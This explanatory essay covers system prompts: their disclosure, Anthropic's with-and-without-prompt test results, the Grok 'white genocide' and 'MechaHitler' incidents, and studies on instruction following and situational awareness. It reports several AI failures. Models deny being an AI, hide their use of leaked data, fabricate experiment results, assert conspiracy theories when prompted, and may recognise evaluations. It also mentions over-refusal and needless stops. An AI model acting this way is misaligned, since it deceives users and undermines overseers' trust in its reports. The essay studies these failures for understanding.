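
The budget office's December 2025 guidance requires agencies to ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a model or system card or similar document, resources for users and a way to report bad answers. The system prompt isn't on this basic list, though agencies that need more detail can ask about it. Vendors give this information to the agency buying the model, and the guidance doesn't require them to publish it.

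The European code of practice covers system prompts, but signing it is voluntary and the companies' reports go only to the AI Office. California's law on advanced AI models, signed in September 2025, requires developers to publish a report when they release a new model. The report must cover things such as the model's intended uses and restrictions, and the largest developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. It doesn't have to include the system prompt.

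European data protection law gives people the right to obtain a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. This should cover the facts that Meta's software fills in about a WhatsApp user, such as gender and home city, but probably doesn't cover Meta's instructions to use those facts without telling the user.

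## What these texts change in a model's behaviour

A rule in a system prompt matters only if it changes the model's behaviour, which testers can check by running the same model with and without the prompt. Anthropic runs this comparison before a release and publishes the results in a system card, its report on a new model's tests and risks.

### Claude with and without its prompt

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, compares the model's behaviour when reached through the API with no system prompt and when given a near-final version of the Claude app's prompt. Testers left out Anthropic's other protections, such as the monitoring of live chats, in both conditions, so the prompt was the only intended difference.

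Some tests are a single request in one of seven languages, and others are whole conversations. For the conversations, Anthropic's experts describe a user's personality, goal and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 plays that user. The tested model passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | No system prompt | Claude app's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful single requests handled safely | 94.67% | 99.53% |
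| Harmless single requests refused | 0% | 0.34% |
| Risky single requests on disordered eating handled safely | 95.69% | 99.43% |
| Conversations passed: suicide and self-harm | 60% (±14) | 94% (±7) |
| Conversations passed: child safety | 84% (±6) | 100% |
| Conversations passed: elections | 90% (±5) | 88% (±6) |

The failure rate on harmful single requests was about an eleventh as high with the prompt as without it. The drawback was small, since Fable 5.1 wrongly refused about one harmless request in 300.

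The biggest change, 34 points, was in conversations about self-harm. The margins of error there are wide because the test was small. If they are 95% margins, Anthropic ran only about 45 conversations in each condition. Even so, a gap that large is very unlikely to be chance.

The system prompt made no detectable difference to conversations about elections. It also had little room to improve political even-handedness, because without any system prompt the model already scored 98.3% on 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political sides.

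This design can't show which sentences changed the model's behaviour, because it compares the whole prompt with no prompt. The condition without a prompt also differs from most products, since operators usually write their own.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, dated 9 June, reports similar results. The share of self-harm conversations that the model passed rose from 58% to 96% in the app, and the share for child safety rose from 88% to 96%. But in June the app condition also included classifiers and the mechanism that passes some requests to another model, so the prompt may not account for all of the improvement, though it probably accounts for most of it. In September, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 without those safeguards passed 100% of the self-harm conversations and 98% of those on child safety. Anthropic had updated some of its tests in the meantime, so the two sets of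 figures are not strictly comparable.

The June results also suggest that newer models depend more on the prompt when users talk about self-harm.

| Model | No system prompt | Claude app | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% | 82% | 8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61% | 85% | 24 points |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58% | 96% | 38 points |

The scores without a system prompt fell from one model to the next, while the scores in the app rose. The margins of error are as large as 14 points, so the fall is less certain than the rise. If the fall is real, people who use a new model through a developer's product may be worse off than before, unless the developer adds similar instructions, as Anthropic encourages.

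A prompt doesn't always help. Sonnet 4.6 passed 92% of the child-safety conversations without a prompt and 85% in the app, which has one. The margins of error are three and four points, so the two ranges meet at 89% and the difference may be chance. Anthropic doesn't comment on it.

### Why some of Claude's rules are there

The system cards also explain several rules in Claude's prompt that look arbitrary on their own. Before the June release, Anthropic's reviewers read test conversations about self-harm and found four faults. The model suggested substitutes for self-harm, such as drawing on the skin with a red marker. It described a user's distress as depression when the user hadn't. It also agreed with people who wanted to avoid professional help, and agreed that self-harm works as a way of coping.

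Anthropic changed the prompt to deal with all four. Fable 5 then suggested fewer substitutes and made fewer diagnoses. The change only partly stopped it from agreeing with people who avoided help, and had less effect on its remarks about self-harm as a way of coping. Anthropic wrote that it might have to fix that fault in training.

By September, the new model suggested substitutes less often even without a prompt. It still sometimes acknowledged that self-harm can bring relief, so Anthropic added the sentence against describing self-harm as effective, which it said "partially mitigated" the problem. The June summary stated more optimistically that prompt updates had largely dealt with the weaknesses on self-harm and child safety. That fits the overall scores, but at least one specific fault remained after two rounds of prompt changes.

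The rules on illegal drugs have a similar history. In June, Anthropic used the prompt to tell Fable 5 not to give doses, timing, drug combinations or ways of taking a drug, even if a user said the advice would reduce harm. Its score on single requests improved significantly. The next model, Fable 5.1, still tended to give such advice when testers removed the prompt. When asked for an injection dose, it refused but then described in detail how to inject more safely. Anthropic's graders counted this kind of response as a failure even when the answers discouraged drug use.

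When Anthropic corrects a fact only in the system prompt, the correction has no effect where that prompt isn't used. For example, Anthropic notes that the model may still recommend NEDA's discontinued helpline to people who use the model through the API.

### When the prompt asks for a falsehood

The same willingness to follow a prompt can make a model less honest. In the MASK test, researchers first establish what a model believes, then pressure it, through the user or the system prompt, to say something else. Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with fewer safeguards, was less honest on 904 questions than the other Claude models released since Mythos Preview.

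Anthropic traced the decline to the system prompt. When a prompt called for it, Mythos 5.1 was more likely to write that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. Its reasoning still identified the claim as false but classed the requested answer as low in harm.

Anthropic also tests whether Claude will deny being an AI. In one set of scenarios, the system prompt gives the model the role of a named human professional, such as an asylum lawyer, and the user asks whether they are talking to a person. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 each acknowledged being an AI in 99% of cases.

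A harder set has stronger instructions to stay in the role and more indirect questions. For example, the user might ask the lawyer to confirm that they are licensed or agree to meet in person. On this set, Fable 5 revealed that it was an AI in only 59% of cases, and Opus 4.7 in 48%. The models had evidently learned to answer the direct question truthfully, but were much less reliable when the user asked for something that only a human could do.

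Another experiment shows that a prompt can have the opposite of its apparently intended effect. Anthropic gave its models problems whose answers they could find in data they weren't supposed to use. In one version, the system prompt called it "cheating" to use such data. This made every Claude model less likely to mention in its final answer that it had used the data. When explicitly asked in the prompt to report any leaked data it had seen, Mythos 5 still failed to do so in about a quarter of cases.

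### Two accidents with Grok

Unlike Anthropic's comparisons, two incidents at xAI in 2025 were unplanned, but they resemble experiments because the company changed Grok's prompt and the public saw the results within hours.

On 14 May 2025, the Grok account on X began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI said the next day that someone had made an unauthorized change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI promised to require a review before employees could edit the prompt, set up round-the-clock monitoring and publish the prompts.

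The timing is strong evidence that the prompt was the cause. A company can't accidentally retrain a model overnight, and the odd replies stopped soon after people noticed them. If the edit applied only to questions about South Africa, Grok badly misjudged when it was relevant. A person told to take a certain line on South Africa would hardly raise the subject in a conversation about a pitcher's salary. But xAI's statement didn't include the wording, and the edit may have told Grok to mention the topic in every reply, in which case Grok was correctly following a bad instruction.

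In the second incident, on 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The first suspected cause was the published line about politically incorrect claims, which xAI removed.

Four days later, xAI gave a different explanation, blaming an update to the software that assembles the bot's instructions. The update had been live for 16 hours and had brought back some old text. The company tested the instructions separately and identified three that it held responsible. The first told Grok to say things as they are and not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. The second told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply. The third told it to reply like a human and keep the post engaging.

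xAI's account includes a plausible mechanism. If a thread was full of extremist posts, a bot that had to match their tone would write another one. On this account, the prompt contained no hateful views, and Grok took them from the users. The same instructions would have looked harmless under a post about gardening.

Ian Bicking, a software developer, objected that a prompt could not have done this to a better-trained model. He argued that many companies tell their assistants to be blunt, funny or informal, and those assistants don't start praising Hitler. A well-trained model told to match the user's tone would still not express hatred, whether or not the prompt ruled it out.

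This objection is compatible with xAI's account of what set off the replies, since removing the lines could have stopped the posts even if the deeper fault was in the training. But it undermines the impression that xAI had found the whole cause. The company's tests showed which lines mattered for Grok, but not how another model would have responded to them. Giving the same instructions and threads to several models would help show that.

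Anthropic's results support Bicking's general point by showing that training affects how far a model will go along with a prompt. Mythos 5.1 wrote moon-landing conspiracy theories more readily than its recent predecessors did, because it treated them as low in harm. The limit came from the model's own judgment, which changed between versions.

### Too many instructions

A system prompt can also fail because it contains too many instructions. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz et al., 2025) tested 20 models by having them write a business report with up to 500 instructions, each requiring a particular word. Given all 500, even the best model followed only 68% of them. Models were also more likely to follow instructions near the beginning of the list.

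These figures don't transfer directly to a chat assistant. All 500 instructions applied to the same report, while most rules in Claude's prompt apply only in certain situations. A request for a pasta recipe doesn't trigger the rules on elections, song lyrics or weapons. The models tested also date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones can probably keep track of more instructions.

*Control Illusion* (Geng et al., 2025) tested models with system prompts and user messages that made incompatible demands about simple matters such as the format of an answer. The models didn't reliably follow the system prompt over the user message. They often used the same format regardless of which message had asked for it.

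Long conversations also weaken the effect of rules. Reviewers of Fable 5.1 found that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in the chat. The Claude app's prompt reduced this but did not eliminate it, which helps explain why Anthropic has a reminder for long conversations.

### Cutting Claude Code's prompt by 80%

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that it had removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models, with "no measurable loss" on its coding tests. Thariq Shihipar's article for Anthropic, *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), explains why.

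When Anthropic's staff read records of their own use of Claude Code, they found single requests that contained both an instruction to leave documentation where appropriate and a conflicting instruction not to add comments. The system prompt, the user and a skill manual might each have contributed a different rule. Claude could usually work out what the user wanted, but had to use some of its reasoning on the contradiction.

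Many rules in the old prompt were right in most cases but not all. It told Claude to write no code comments by default, and never more than one short line. This prevented older models from filling programs with useless or incorrect remarks, but it was bad advice for complicated code that needed a paragraph of explanation. The new prompt tells Claude to match the surrounding code, including how many comments it has.

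The team had a similar problem with testing. Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, explained in an interview that the old prompt required the model to check every change to what users see on the screen (transcript in Willison, 2026, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*). Wu gave the example of a user who asks for a quick fix to the wording on a button, where running the whole program would waste time. The team limited the rule to larger changes, but Wu wasn't satisfied with that either, because it is unclear what counts as large.

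Shihipar's view that examples hold newer models back contradicts standard advice on writing prompts, and Willison said in the interview that it upset his own understanding. According to Shihipar in The Decoder, prompts were at first short and full of examples, grew longer as models got better at following them, and are now getting shorter again.

The 80% figure includes text that Anthropic moved elsewhere as well as text it deleted, so it doesn't mean that most of the old prompt was useless. Instructions for code review, for instance, are now in a separate manual that Claude opens when it needs them, so they still influence what it does. Notes on how to use a tool are now only in the tool's description, whereas the old prompt sometimes had them in two places because earlier models needed the repetition.

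The shorter prompt is also only for the most advanced models. Wu said that older ones keep the full version because they lack the judgment to do without it. The same rule can therefore be necessary for one of a company's current models and a hindrance to another.

The evidence is also mostly about programming. Wu said the team isn't fully confident that a change to the prompt improves the product. The team mainly tests whether Claude completes coding tasks, and has been adding tests for habits that annoy people, such as telling users to go to sleep or stopping after two of five steps to ask whether to continue. Important rules about manners or safety could be removed from a prompt without affecting a coding score.

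Signs of the same development appeared a year earlier. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) compared the prompts before and after the September 2025 release and counted 26 lines removed and seven added, out of 188. Some of the removed lines looked like quick fixes that training had since made unnecessary. Developers who use Anthropic's models now also need to remove outdated instructions, and Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* has a section on instructions written for earlier models.

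This is consistent with the large effect of the Claude app's prompt on conversations about self-harm. A prompt makes the most difference where training has left a fault. If a model already writes sensible comments, a rule about comments can only make them worse.

### Does being told count as situational awareness?

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, and its ability to use that knowledge. A system prompt supplies much of that knowledge directly. Researchers care about situational awareness partly because a model that can recognize a test might behave well only during tests.

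*Me, Myself, and AI* (Laine et al., 2024) introduced the first large test of this ability, the Situational Awareness Dataset, which has more than 13,000 questions. Some require a model to recognize its own writing or predict its own behavior. Others require it to tell whether a text comes from a test or from real use, or to follow an instruction that it can follow only if it knows what it is.

The researchers put the questions to 16 models, with and without a short text that told the model it was a large language model, gave its name and asked it to take this into account. The text tended to raise the scores of chat models. All the models did better than chance even without it, but the best, Claude 3 Opus, was far below human level on some tasks. The results are out of date as a measure of ability, since every model in the study is several generations old. The design is still useful because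 it separates what a model learned in training from what it can do with a description of itself.

Later studies found more self-knowledge that didn't come from a prompt. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of a behavior without describing it. When asked, a model that had learned to write insecure code said that its code was insecure. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues mixed test questions with records of real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test question as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for humans.

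This knowledge is patchy. Many models, for example, name the wrong developer. Companies fill the gaps because an assistant that doesn't know the date or its own tools is less useful. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith argued more broadly that developers have strong incentives to build systems that plan and understand the world they act in, because many valuable tasks require both. A system that understands the world well will tend to understand its own place in it. On this view, a company can't withhold situational awareness without making its product worse.

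System prompts fit the argument well. Someone at OpenAI or Anthropic can add the date just to get fewer wrong answers about deadlines, without wanting a self-aware model. An agent needs even more information, such as which accounts the user is logged in to and how many tokens are left.

A model can repeat a fact from its prompt without reasoning from it. ChatGPT can answer "GPT-5" because that answer is in its prompt. It is harder for a model to notice that the date is six months after its knowledge cutoff and conclude that a minister may have been replaced. Gemini 3 had the correct date in its prompt and still treated the present as fiction.

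Anthropic's tests for what it calls situational hallucinations come closer to measuring use. Testers gave Mythos 5 a set of 500 requests to run code, read a file or do similar tasks without the necessary tool, and the right response was to say that the tool was missing. Mythos 5 invented no results in 87% of cases. Anthropic built this set from cases that an earlier model got wrong, so users would see fewer failures than this. In another 500 requests, something else was missing, such as an attachment or an earlier conversation, and the model handled 82% correctly. A model can correctly identify itself as Claude and still respond as if it could run a program when it can't.

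A model may even have the information without it affecting the answer. While rewriting a browser game in a chat without tools, an early version of Mythos 5.1 reported that its second strategy "wins decisively" in its runs, though it hadn't run anything. Anthropic used a second model to translate the first one's internal activity into words, and the translation described the passage as a made-up experiment. Such translations can be wrong, but this one suggests that the model had the relevant fact about its situation and wrote the opposite.

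A cleaner way to test whether a supplied identity matters is to change only that. Anthropic asked Claude models to grade records of bad behavior, sometimes telling them that Claude had produced the record and sometimes that a different company's model had. Mythos 5.1 was more lenient when told the record was Claude's, by about 0.1 points out of 10. The records were identical, so the model must have connected the name with itself or at least favored it. The effect was very small, whereas the false identity lines that Lehr and colleagues gave GPT-4o almost reversed its preferences.

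A model can't tell from this information whether a conversation is real, because a tester can copy the production prompt word for word. Anthropic came close to doing so when it compared the app with the API. The model received the same name, product facts and rules as in an ordinary chat, but another copy of Claude played the user.

If a model recognizes such a test, the clues must come from elsewhere, such as a user who is a little too consistent. Anthropic found a possible case in a simulated conversation spanning many months with a user who had become dependent on the model. Mythos 5.1 behaved well and kept directing the user to friends and a therapist. Nothing in the conversation mentioned a test, but the translation of the model's internal activity several times described the conversation as a graded exercise.
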